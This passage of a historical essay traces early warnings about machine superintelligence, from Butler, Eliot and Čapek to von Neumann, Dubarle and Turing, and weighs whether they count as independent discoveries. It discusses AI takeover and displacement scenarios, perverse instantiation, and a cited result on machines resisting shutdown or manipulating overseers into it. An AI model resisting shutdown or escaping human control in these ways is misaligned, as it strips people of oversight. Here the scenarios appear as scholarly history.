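# Independent Multiple Discoveries of Machine-Superintelligence Risk, 1950 to 2000

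## The claim, and what counts as discovering it independently

Machine-superintelligence risk is the possibility that people will build machines far more capable than themselves at practically every intellectual task and then be unable to control them. Such a machine is a superintelligence, which the British statistician I. J. Good called an "ultraintelligent machine". The feared outcomes range from people losing their say over how the world runs to human extinction.

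Histories of the idea tend to name the same few people. They usually start with Alan Turing, the English mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science. Next are Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), and then Good. Later come the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The six men worked in different fields, and about fifty years separate Turing's statements from Joy's.

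Such a list looks like a case of multiple discovery, the sociologists' term for two or more people independently reaching the same finding. If it is, perhaps anyone who thinks about computers for long enough will arrive at the same worry. But the list could also have more ordinary explanations. Good might have got the idea from Turing, and Vinge from Good, or all of them might have got it from older books. Or they may have said rather different things, which readers now group together because they know how the subject developed.

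### Four claims in one warning

The discovery attributed to these people consists of four claims: machines can exceed human intellect (*surpassing*); such machines can then improve machines faster than people can (*self-improvement*); people may be unable to direct or stop them (*control*); and people may lose their place to the machines or die out (*displacement*).

A person can hold either the surpassing claim or the control claim without the other. Suppose that in 1955 a railway engineer writes an article about an automatic signalling system. He says the machine is less intelligent than any signalman and will never redesign itself, but acts so quickly that trains will have collided before anyone notices a mistake. He is making only the control claim. A colleague writes in to disagree. She says machines will one day outthink people, and that this will be good because a machine always obeys.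 She holds the surpassing claim and rejects the control claim. A historian who listed both as early warnings about superintelligence would be grouping two people who share neither claim.

The claims depend on one another less than they seem to. Self-improvement requires machines to surpass people only at designing machines. Control can fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, such as speed or a badly worded instruction. Displacement can happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants, if the owners no longer need anybody else. None of the four claims is a warning by itself, because a person may expect all of these things to happen and welcome them.

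People who say that an early author "foresaw the risk" generally mean that he expected machines to surpass people, doubted that people could control them, and thought the machines might then displace people. Self-improvement explains why there might be little time to react.

### Multiples, singletons and rediscoveries

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), shortened "independent multiple discoveries" to "multiples". He used the word for discoveries that people make at about the same time and for rediscoveries, which somebody makes years later without knowing of the earlier discovery. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person has made.

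The stock example of a multiple discovery is the differential calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both invented in the seventeenth century by different routes. In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2018), the mathematician Robin Whitty associates Newton's route with astronomy and Leibniz's with infinitesimals, or infinitely small quantities. He borrows another reviewer's word for this, "convergence", and would like to build a general framework on it, but admits that such a framework has so far been elusive.

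A rediscovery can come decades after the original discovery. The economist Jürg Niehans gives an example in *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie* (1992), a study of multiple discoveries in economic theory. In 1850 Johann Heinrich von Thünen published a theory of incomes in which labour and capital each earn as much as the last worker or machine adds to production. Forty years later the American John Bates Clark invented the theory again. Niehans blames Thünen's exposition, which obscured the insight with a long-winded and partly mistaken argument full of farming arithmetic. Clark had studied in Germany and could have come across Thünen's book there, but according to Niehans he hardly read books at all.

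Some gaps are longer still. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the algebraic structures used to describe symmetry. Camille Jordan had published most of it in a treatise in 1870. Peter Cameron, whom Whitty quotes, suspects that mathematicians neglected Jordan's result because they had little use for it until they classified the finite simple groups much later. People could have neglected an early remark about thinking machines for a similar reason, because no such machines existed yet.

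Singletons are harder to interpret. Niehans observes that a discovery may be made only once because news of it spread and nobody needed to make it again. In his view, a singleton is informative only if the discovery was important and went unnoticed for a long time, and still nobody repeated it. His example is Richard Cantillon, who in the first half of the eighteenth century described a model of the economy that traced all prices back to land. The model was consistent and, within narrow assumptions, correct. It could have saved later economists from error, but they overlooked it and no one came up with it again.

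Multiples are a by-product of poor communication. As Niehans says, if every discovery reached all potential co-discoverers at once and free of charge, nothing would be discovered twice. A run of similar statements is therefore weaker evidence of a multiple when it comes from people who read the same journals and knew the same colleagues than when it comes from strangers.

### The theory behind the word

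Merton traces the modern discussion to the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, whose paper *The Superorganic* (1917) dealt in part with repeated discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas, two sociologists at Columbia University, supplied the evidence that people still cite. Their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel case they could find between 1420 and 1901.

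One of Ogburn and Thomas's examples is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. They asked whether it was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In Niehans's reconstruction of the general argument, human ability stays roughly constant from one generation to the next, yet inventions come in clusters, with several people arriving at the same one. What changes before an invention appears must therefore be what the two sociologists called "culture", which Niehans would call the state of knowledge. The argument requires the inventors to have worked separately, and the evidence for that is uneven. Ogburn and Thomas named five men who were each said to be the sole discoverer of the steamboat, but such competing claims are better evidence of a dispute over credit than of independent work.

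Merton took the idea further in a 1961 paper, quoted in the University of Turku blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He called singletons the "residual cases" that need special explanation, reversing the usual view that multiples are the curiosity. He hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that appear to have been made only once. For example, many of the physicist Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them without him, so the qualities of his mind cannot explain those results.

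The hypothesis of multiple independent discovery was itself discovered many times. Merton counts Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many who noticed multiples and drew the same conclusion, and he finds the hypothesis's main ingredients in Francis Bacon, some 350 years before his own paper. He was struck by how little the idea had developed since then, as though it were "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". The idea of machine-superintelligence risk might have a similar history, with many authors stating it and few building on their predecessors' work.

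Merton thought discoveries become inevitable only once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are attending to the problem, whether because society needs an answer or because the science itself has led them there. But he called the conditions for inevitability "still poorly identified". Historians seldom know how many people worked on a problem and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people it takes to make success likely within a given time.

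The condition about attention looks doubtful in the case of superintelligence. Electronic computers existed by 1950, and nobody needed more than that to start speculating about better ones. Many engineers were thinking about how to build them, but it is unclear how many were thinking about what would happen to people if the machines surpassed them. If only a handful were, Merton's theory gives no reason to expect several independent discoveries.

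### Testing for independence

Two authors count as co-discoverers only if they worked independently and found the same thing.

The evidence for independence comes in three grades. *Declared borrowing* means that the author names the earlier source, in the text or in a later recollection. *Probable contact* covers authors who name no source, but whose workplace, meetings, vocabulary or reading make borrowing likely. *No known contact* means that nobody has found evidence that the author knew of an earlier statement. This is weaker than proof of independence, because letters go missing and most conversations leave no record.

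Mathematics has examples from both ends of the range. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson both proved the theorem in algebra that now carries Wedderburn's name alone. Whitty notes that the main protagonists were at the same institution and in close touch during the critical period, which makes this a clear case of probable contact. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers, are at the other end. They were published in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Specialists who looked into possible links between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. The six people on the usual list of AI warnings were much less separated than Seki and Bernoulli, since they all published in English and within a single lifetime.

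Cases between the two ends of the scale take judgement to grade. Clark could have learned of Thünen's theory during his time in Germany, and a strict examiner might record probable contact on that ground alone, but his reading habits count against it. Whitty mentions a harder case, a theorem about groups named after Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Évariste Galois had found it slightly earlier, and it is quite conceivable that Cauchy knew. One historian has considered whether Cauchy disregarded Galois's ideas on political or religious grounds. Someone who borrowed an idea but disregarded its source for such reasons would leave no acknowledgement to find.

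An author's own word is better evidence for borrowing than against it. Science rewards originality, so scientists lose credit by naming a predecessor but not by remembering that they had the idea alone. Merton found the record of priority disputes full of self-serving lapses of memory. He also observed that when a biography says its subject cared little about priority, the reader will probably find him fighting over it a few pages later. For example, Harvey Cushing described his fellow surgeon W. S. Halsted as indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages after citing this remark, one book prints a letter in which Halsted insists that he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. A recollection such as "I had not read him at the time" may well be true, but it cannot establish independence on its own.

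Two authors can also be independent of each other without being isolated. Merton compared the scientist who supposes that he works alone to Robinson Crusoe, and called the figure an illusion, because researchers who have never met still respond to much the same social and intellectual pressures. Two authors may therefore have similar ideas because each drew separately on a *common source*, an earlier text or tradition. Neither influenced the other, so a search for contact between them would find none, but it would be misleading to say that the idea had been discovered twice if both took it from the same novel.

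### Testing for sameness

The other test asks which of the four claims an author made, and whether they were his main point. Specifying the claim can change who counts as a discoverer, as an example from economics shows. Textbooks commonly credit William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras with a triple discovery of marginal utility in the early 1870s. Niehans looks at one proposition, that people spread their income over different goods so that the last mark they spend on each brings the same satisfaction. Hermann Heinrich Gossen had published it in 1854 in a book that few people read. Jevons found it again in 1871, and Walras did so in 1874 with some help from a mathematician. Niehans writes that Menger did not reach it.

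Niehans also separates such a proposition from everyday wisdom. Anyone of average intelligence can work out that a second helping pleases less than the first, and he supposes that the Old Testament writers knew it. When thousands of people have had the same thought, the repetition needs no explanation. The bare idea of a machine that will not stop when its owner wants it to is perhaps everyday wisdom too. The self-improvement claim is more like Gossen's law because it has several steps. A machine that is better than people at designing machines makes a better machine, which then makes a better one again. If two authors set out the same steps in the same order, the match needs explaining.

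The question of the main point goes back to the economist Don Patinkin and a dispute about John Maynard Keynes. Several economists seemed to have anticipated the theory of employment in Keynes's *General Theory* (1936), notably Michał Kalecki in Poland and the Stockholm school in Sweden. Patinkin rejects the claim for both in *Anticipations of the General Theory?* (1984). He argues that these economists were mostly working on other problems, and that where the problem was similar, their treatment of it was not part of their "central messages". His *Michał Kalecki and the General Theory* (1989) states the general rule that a scientist should get credit for a discovery only if it belongs to the central message of his writings, so that they show he "really meant it".

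The rule guards against a common mistake in the search for forerunners, which is to pick one sentence out of a long book because it resembles something famous. But *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, a paper on the sociology of multiple discoveries in economics, objects that such a narrow focus misses real anticipations. Several German economists had developed and applied Keynesian theories before Keynes's book appeared, then rejected parts of Keynesian economics once it was out. Because their central message differed from his, Patinkin's rule excludes them, even though they reached much of the same theory first.

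Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Patinkin wants to know who deserves the credit, so it is fair to ask whether an author meant what he wrote and saw where it led. For finding out whether an idea was in general circulation, passing remarks are useful evidence. A speaker who mentions in half a sentence that the machines may take over, without explaining, evidently expects the audience to follow. It is sensible to record both what each author claimed and how much weight he gave it.

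Possibly nobody discovered the whole claim. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, came to this view of the conservation of energy, for which historians had named several simultaneous discoverers. In a passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn sees the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of elements that scientists soon combined into the theory, rather than a simultaneous discovery. The four claims about machines could be elements of this kind. If different authors supplied different claims and a later generation combined them, readers who know only the combination will tend to find it in every early text that contains part of it.

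### Why a warning is harder to compare

Mathematicians can check whether two people have discovered the same theorem. In the late 1920s Kazimierz Kuratowski in Poland and two Americans, Orrin Frink and Paul Althaus Smith, characterised the networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without any lines crossing. Kuratowski presented his result as part of a problem about curves in topology, while the Americans wrote about graphs, and their version was reduced to a one-line abstract. A mathematician can still establish that the two results are the same. Inventions allow a rougher check, such as whether a boat moves under steam.

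Warnings about superintelligence between 1950 and 2000 came with no proof, and nobody could demonstrate the danger because no such machine existed. Agreement among the people who gave the warnings cannot replace a demonstration. Merton says that multiples help to confirm a discovery, but he adds that people have occasionally arrived at the same error independently. When two laboratories report the same result, each has at least run the experiment. Six people who make the same forecast may all have reasoned from one mistaken assumption, and they could not have discovered the mistake by observation in the twentieth century.

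Authors can use words like "intelligence" and "control" to mean very different things. Two authors may both write that machines will take over, but one may mean within thirty years and the other in the remote future, or one may be serious and the other enlivening an after-dinner speech. Two others may have the same idea but share almost no vocabulary. The comparison therefore has to go claim by claim, taking the date and audience into account. The result will often be mixed, as when two authors agree that machines will surpass humans but disagree about whether humans can control them.

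## Warnings about machine successors in print before 1950

By 1950, an educated person could have read many warnings about machine successors. Most were satire or fiction, and the oldest was almost ninety years old. Any of them could be a common source for the later warnings.

### Machines as a new kingdom of life

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter from "Cellarius" titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery.

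Butler suggests that all machines descend from the lever and that they have advanced to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, much faster than animals and plants have progressed. In his account, usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. People also keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expects to become for them what intellect has been for humanity. He concludes that, in the course of ages, people will find themselves the inferior race.

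Butler compares people living under the machines to horses and dogs. He expects the machines to treat people kindly because they will need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He notes that machinery already helps to make machinery, but he thinks the day when two steam engines can produce a third is very remote. In his account, people lose control by becoming dependent on machines. Every day more of them spend their lives tending machines, although nobody decides to hand over power. He calls for "war to the death", in which people destroy every machine at once and return to the primeval condition of the race. If that is impossible, he says, human servitude has already begun.

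The letter contains the surpassing and control claims, and a mild form of the displacement claim in which people lose their supremacy but survive and are probably better off. It contains only half of the self-improvement claim, because the machines improve quickly but it is people who improve them.

In his preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon* (1901), Butler recalled that he had enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the original *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel about a country that has given up machinery. In the novel, a learned Erewhonian makes the case against machines in a treatise called *The Book of the Machines*. It begins by arguing that an observer who knew no science, seeing the earth when it was a hot, cooling ball, would have denied that anything conscious could ever come from it, so people should not be too sure that consciousness cannot arise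 in machines. The Erewhonians' remedy is a little less drastic than the one in the letter. They destroy only the inventions of the previous 271 years, a figure they settle on after several years of argument over a mangle used by washerwomen.

In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd proposition can become with a little ingenuity. His concealed target was *The Analogy of Religion*, a 1736 work by the theologian Joseph Butler. In the more guarded preface to the second edition, dated a month later, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He then told Darwin in another letter that the new edition made clear his "having intended no villainy by the machines".

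Butler had a motive for these disclaimers, two of which he addressed to Darwin himself: reviewers had accused him of ridiculing Darwin, whom he admired. But the 1863 letter already reads like a joke. It calls a pocket watch a "little animal", remarks on courtship between engines, and recommends exterminating machines that it has just described as kindly masters. In a second article for *The Press*, Butler treated machines as extra limbs of the human body, and by his own account in 1901, this second view led him to a theory he still believed. Butler would get no credit for the warning under Patinkin's test, which is whether an author "really meant it".

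Although Butler's warning was a joke, it could still have been a common source for later writers, because it was easy to find. The first edition of *Erewhon* sold out in about three weeks, and more editions followed. Butler's letter was reprinted in London in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), and *The Press* ran an article about it in 1935. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk.

Butler also had to defend his independence. Many people credited the success of *Erewhon* to *The Coming Race* (1871), Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel about a superior people living underground. Butler replied that he had written all but the last twenty pages, and a few stray sentences, before he saw an advertisement for the other book. He had left his manuscript with a publisher on 1 May 1871, and he avoided reading *The Coming Race* until he had returned his final proofs. When he read it, he was surprised by the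 "many little points of similarity". This is better evidence than most recollections of this kind, because he gave it within about a year and included a date the publisher could have contradicted.

Bulwer-Lytton's title reappears in George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race*, a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator argues with his friend Trost, who promises that machinery will soon do all the unpleasant work. The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones, and he wonders whether "steely organisms" will one day replace people. Trost answers, much as Butler had in his second article, that machines are extensions of the human body and will cease when people do.

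The narrator argues against Trost from one of Trost's own opinions, that better machines need less and less tending. Eventually there may be a machine that finds its own materials, repairs itself and reproduces. Natural selection would then drive people out. By that time most people would have degenerated for lack of work, and the cleverest would have worn out their nerves trying to follow what the machines were doing. The machines would then rule the planet, carrying on processes as intricate as human language without being conscious of anything.

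In Butler's account, humans survive because the machines need them. Eliot removes that need, which turns the claim that machines will displace humans into a claim that humans will go extinct. She also claims that machines will surpass humans. Her machines evolve, perhaps in ways no inventor foresaw, but none deliberately designs a better machine. She barely addresses control, since nobody in her future tries to stop the process.

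When Trost asks whose premises these are, the narrator replies that they "seem to be flying about in the air with other germs" and that nobody really holds them. Eliot names no source for the argument. She may well have known *Erewhon*, which had been a success in London seven years earlier. But the narrator's answer suggests that by 1879 a writer could treat the idea as already in circulation.

### Robots that rebel and robots that obey

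In the twentieth century, playwrights and science-fiction magazine writers took up the theme. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot". His robots are artificial workers made of living tissue rather than metal. They grow in power and intelligence, revolt, and kill everyone except one man. The play contains the control and displacement claims in their most violent form, and to some extent the surpassing claim. It has no self-improvement, and the robots cannot even make more of themselves because a human character has burned the formula.

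In "The Last Evolution" (1932), a story by the American science-fiction writer John W. Campbell, aliens attack the earth, the human race and the invaders both perish, and humanity's machines inherit the solar system. The machines surpass and displace their makers without turning on them, so the story involves no failure of control.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), by contrast, robots do harm by following their Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Because almost anything a person does carries some risk, the robots interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist. People lose control without any revolt or malice, because the instruction leaves out most of what they care about. They are displaced in that they have nothing left to do, rather like Butler's well-kept horses. The robots far outdo people at practical work, but the story does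 not depend on their redesigning themselves.

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about the danger, cites Williamson's story as an example of "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a machine fulfilling the wording of a goal in a way the goal's author would hate. Williamson described this mechanism decades before the term existed. Isaac Asimov had been working on a similar problem since 1942, in stories about robots whose sensible-looking Three Laws lead to trouble.

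Williamson and Asimov both published these stories in *Astounding Science Fiction*, which Campbell edited, so the three men were probably in contact. Together they presented the control problem to a large magazine readership before any of the scientists on the usual list had published a warning about superintelligence.

### Machines that build better machines

The self-improvement claim also appeared in Campbell's magazine story "The Machine" (1935). In the story, a race on a planet of the star Sirius builds machines that can think and assigns several of them scientific problems, including how to make a better thinking machine. The machine given that task progresses slowly at first, but "as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly". The story describes the whole self-improvement loop, including the acceleration, twenty-four years before Good did.

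In Campbell's story, the Machine comes to earth and looks after people until they can no longer look after themselves. Butler also described this dependence, but Campbell's Machine recognizes the problem and leaves for people's own good. Campbell claims in the story that machines can surpass humans and improve themselves, but he does not use the idea to frighten readers, and he assumes that a machine far beyond human understanding would be benevolent.

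John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design early electronic computers, treated machines that build machines as a problem in logic. He lectured on it in 1948, and again at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He used "automaton" to mean any system that carries out operations by itself, and asked whether one automaton could build another as complicated as itself.

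Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods some of their descendants have become much more complicated. At first sight, a machine could not build another as complex as itself, because it must contain both a full description of the new machine and the equipment for building it. Each machine should therefore be simpler than its builder, and after enough generations nothing interesting would be left.

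Von Neumann's solution has three parts and an instruction tape. Part A builds whatever the tape describes, and part B copies any tape. Part C has A build the new machine, then has B copy the tape, and finally puts the copy inside the new machine. If the tape describes A, B and C themselves, the result is another complete machine with its own tape, which can repeat the process. If the tape also describes an additional device D, the machine produces something more complicated than itself, and the offspring inherits the longer tape. A chance change to the description of D is also inherited, much like a mutation.

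Von Neumann said that an automaton must be complicated enough to contain all the parts needed for self-reproduction. Automata below this minimum level can produce only simpler ones, while those above it can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". In the Illinois lectures he said that synthesis above this level could, with the right arrangement, become "explosive", meaning that "each automaton will produce other automata which are more complex" and have greater potential than itself.

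Muehlhauser thinks these words come very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. As in that idea, each generation exceeds its parent and the chain has no obvious end. But a more complex machine need not be more intelligent or better at designing machines. The improvement also comes from somebody writing a longer tape or an accident changing it, whereas Campbell's machine gets better by thinking about the problem. Von Neumann had removed an objection to the self-improvement claim, that machines could only build machines inferior to themselves. His account of the threshold carries no warning. In it he did not compare the automata with human intellect, or ask whether anyone could stop the process or what would happen to people if it continued.

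Von Neumann's 1948 lecture did not appear in print until 1951, and his Illinois lectures not until 1966. Before publication, only people who had heard him speak, or knew someone who had, could have borrowed from them.

### A machine for governing

The newest machines had already prompted a political warning in the press. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* was published jointly in Paris and the United States on 22 October 1948. On 28 December, *Le Monde* ran a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar whom Futuribles, a French centre for the study of the future, describes as a religious scholar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first responses to the book in the general press, and notes that hardly any true computers existed when Dubarle wrote it, and none in France.

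Dubarle thought the new calculating machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. In a text reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), he grouped them with machines for sorting information, predicting an aircraft's path, running a postal-cheque office or playing chess. All of them, he wrote, gather information and work on it until they reach a conclusion or a decision, and even in their infancy they plainly outclass the brain's organic powers. He asked whether a state apparatus of this kind could take over political decisions.

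Dubarle saw no obstacle in principle to a governing machine. It would have to reason with probabilities, because human affairs are uncertain, but the anti-aircraft predictor already did that. It would also have to choose the best move, as a chess machine does. Dubarle treated politics as a game in von Neumann's mathematical sense, with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only coordinator of all the partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. The state could impose this choice just by playing well, without outside violence.

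Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, partly because of the quantity of information involved but more because people change the rules as they play. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. As far as he could judge, only two things could make prediction stable enough. The masses would have to be either unaware of the game, so that informed players could exploit them, or willing to leave it to a few privileged leaders. He imagined the result as a vast world city where deliberate injustice was the only condition for the "statistical happiness" of the masses, a world worse than hell for any clear-sighted person.

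Dubarle drew openly on older books. The political monster in his conclusion is Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, and his repeated phrase "le meilleur des mondes" is the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). He claimed that machines would surpass people only in calculating and handling information. In his account, the governing machine stays under its owners' control and works as intended, while everyone outside the state loses control to the people who run it. His warning about loss of control differs in this respect from those of Butler and Čapek. Wiener discussed the review in a 1950 book and disagreed with Dubarle about where the danger lay.

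### The missing connection

By 1950, three of the four claims had long been public. *Erewhon* had made the surpassing claim. Butler had put the displacement claim mildly, while Eliot and Čapek had described outright extinction. The control claim had appeared in several versions, in which people grew dependent on machines, fought them and lost, or gave them a badly chosen order. The self-improvement claim was much rarer. Campbell had stated it in a pulp magazine, and von Neumann had described something like it to specialist audiences.

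None of these works gave self-improvement as the reason people might lose control. Campbell's self-improving Machine is kind. In Butler, Čapek and Williamson, where people come to harm, the machines owe their powers to human makers, and Eliot's owe theirs to human design or blind evolution. None of these writers had seriously argued that people who built thinking machines should prepare for the danger beforehand. The nearest thing to a policy was Butler's proposal to destroy every machine, which he said was a joke. A scientist who announced after 1950 that machines would one day take over could therefore have found that idea in a good public library. The argument that machines would escape control because they could redesign themselves is stronger evidence of new thinking, since no single book available then contained it.

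## Turing and Wiener, 1947 to 1964

In the late 1940s, Alan Turing in England and Norbert Wiener in the United States both began to tell the public what thinking machines might do to people. Of the people usually listed as discoverers of this risk, they come closest to a simultaneous discovery, although they had met and both cited Samuel Butler.

### Turing's learning machines

Turing came to the danger through the question of whether a machine could think, which he answered in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of May 1951. He argued that a digital computer can do the work of any other calculating machine if someone programs it to work out what that machine would do. If the brain is also a machine, and calculation can in principle predict its behaviour, then a computer with enough storage and speed can imitate it. Turing guessed that this would take a machine at least a hundred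 times as large as the computer at Manchester University, where he worked. The harder problem was that nobody knew what the program should contain. He compared writing it to writing about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer has too little paper and would not know what to write even with enough.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it what he thought programmers could not write. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the machine as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped the experimenter's intelligence would make the process faster than natural evolution.

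In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a radio discussion programme, Turing suggested that a good schoolmaster who knew nothing about the machine's inner workings should teach it. The mechanic who had built the machine could keep it running but not help teach it. Nobody would specify in advance what the machine would do once taught.

Turing therefore had to answer a famous remark by Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that a machine does only what its programmers order, but he saw no reason to suppose that they know the consequences of their orders. Someone can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a machine did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would say that the machine had originated it.

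Near the end of *A Heretical Theory*, Turing assumes for the sake of argument that intelligent machines are possible, and concludes that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Once machine thinking had started, he argues, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He also expects intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thinks they would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

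The passage contains the surpassing claim and the control claim. It only hints at displacement, since people keep their lives and even their work, although the work now consists of keeping up with the machines. Self-improvement is only partly present, because the machines get better without human help, through learning and conversation, but none of them designs a better machine. The step to control is the weakest part. Turing gives a reason to expect that machines will become cleverer than people, then goes straight to their being in charge. He refers to a satirical novel instead of explaining why they would want control or how they would get it.

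In the May talk, Turing considered how people might keep control. If a machine can think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. The "even if" leaves open whether switching off would work, and Turing's complaint is that people would lose rank in either case.

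Later researchers found that a reliable off switch is harder to design than it looks. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes a result by Soares and colleagues about a machine that chooses whichever action it values most. If the machine values being shut down too little, it will resist, and if it values it too much, it will push its overseers into pressing the button. Turing did not look into this problem, and mentioned the power switch only as an example in a subordinate clause.

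### Prophecy or mockery

Turing made separate predictions about when machines would pass for human and when they might supersede people. In May 1951 he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed his test. He thought that if machines superseded people at all, they would almost certainly do so within the next thousand years, and he called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He contrasted it with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake people, which nobody expects for several million years.

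Turing expected a long wait for the first thinking machine, followed by rapid change. The thousand years is an outer limit for the whole process rather than an estimate, whereas "it would not take long" in *A Heretical Theory* refers only to the interval between the first thinking machine and machines that outdo everyone.

Commentators disagree about how seriously Turing meant any of it. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* presents him as "a voice of sanity" in a panic. Newspapers in the 1940s had warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and that people might end as "degenerate serfs" or die out. When a trial version of the ACE, a computer Turing had designed, went on display, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. According to this reading, Turing mocked both the alarmists and the enthusiasts, and signalled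 his irony by citing *Erewhon*.

The case depends on some loose quotation. It combines remarks from Turing's two broadcasts, so that the pig and the rat seem to follow directly from the mention of *Erewhon*. It also relies on his calling the prospect "remote" but omits the rest of the sentence, where he said that it was not astronomically remote and "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". He would hardly have added that if he had been trying to calm the public. A little later in the same talk, Turing noted that speakers on this subject customarily offer "a grain of comfort" by naming something that no machine will ever do, and he declined to offer any.

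Other scholars read Turing's takeover passages as humor of some kind. Gonçalves (2023) collects their views in *Irony with a Point*. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the passages as "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot heard "gentle mockery" with a "serious edge". Gonçalves himself thinks Turing was satirizing intellectuals. In a 1948 report, Turing observed that intellectuals were as unwilling as anyone else to admit the possibility of a rival in intellectual power, and that "they have more to lose". In the 1950 paper, he called this attitude the "Heads in the Sand" objection. He thought it too weak to need refuting, and suggested that the people who raised it should look for consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

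Gonçalves concludes that Turing hoped the machines would humble intellectuals and spread power more evenly through society. If so, Turing saw the takeover more as something to hope for than to fear. Gonçalves also shows that Turing made some version of the argument every year from 1947 to 1951, which is hard to square with Copeland's dismissal. Repetition alone doesn't rule out a joke, but Turing kept returning to this one when he had a serious case to make. A fellow mathematician at his Cambridge college remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

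Turing's statements and work fit a forecast better than a warning. He believed machines would probably surpass people, and he thought it was reasonable to be anxious about this. He admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, but he thought conjectures did no harm if everyone knew they were conjectures. He proposed no precautions. In the 1948 report he called the objection to having intellectual rivals "purely emotional", and he kept trying to create such rivals.

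Patinkin's central-message test separates Turing's surpassing claim from his control claim. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the 1950 paper as propaganda, to make philosophers and scientists take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. The surpassing claim follows closely from that message, but Turing made the control claim only as a closing remark.

### Who could have heard Turing

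Most of what Turing said about machines overtaking people was not published while he was alive. He gave his first known talk on the subject, the *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, to the London Mathematical Society, and wrote *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) for his employer, the National Physical Laboratory. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, neither text was published before he died in 1954. The report came out in 1968, and the archive's copy of the lecture has a 1986 copyright date. His 1950 paper was available to anyone in the philosophy journal *Mind*, but the dreadful consequences of thinking machines appear in it only as an objection that Turing was making fun of.

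Both of the 1951 talks were broadcast on radio. The BBC aired *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. In the chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012) of her reissued biography of Turing, his mother recalled that he refused to listen to the first broadcast with her but "plucked up courage" for the second. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, cites a 1949 estimate that a typical broadcast on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow station, had about 90,000 listeners. Academics, artists and other intellectuals made up an unusually large share of that audience.

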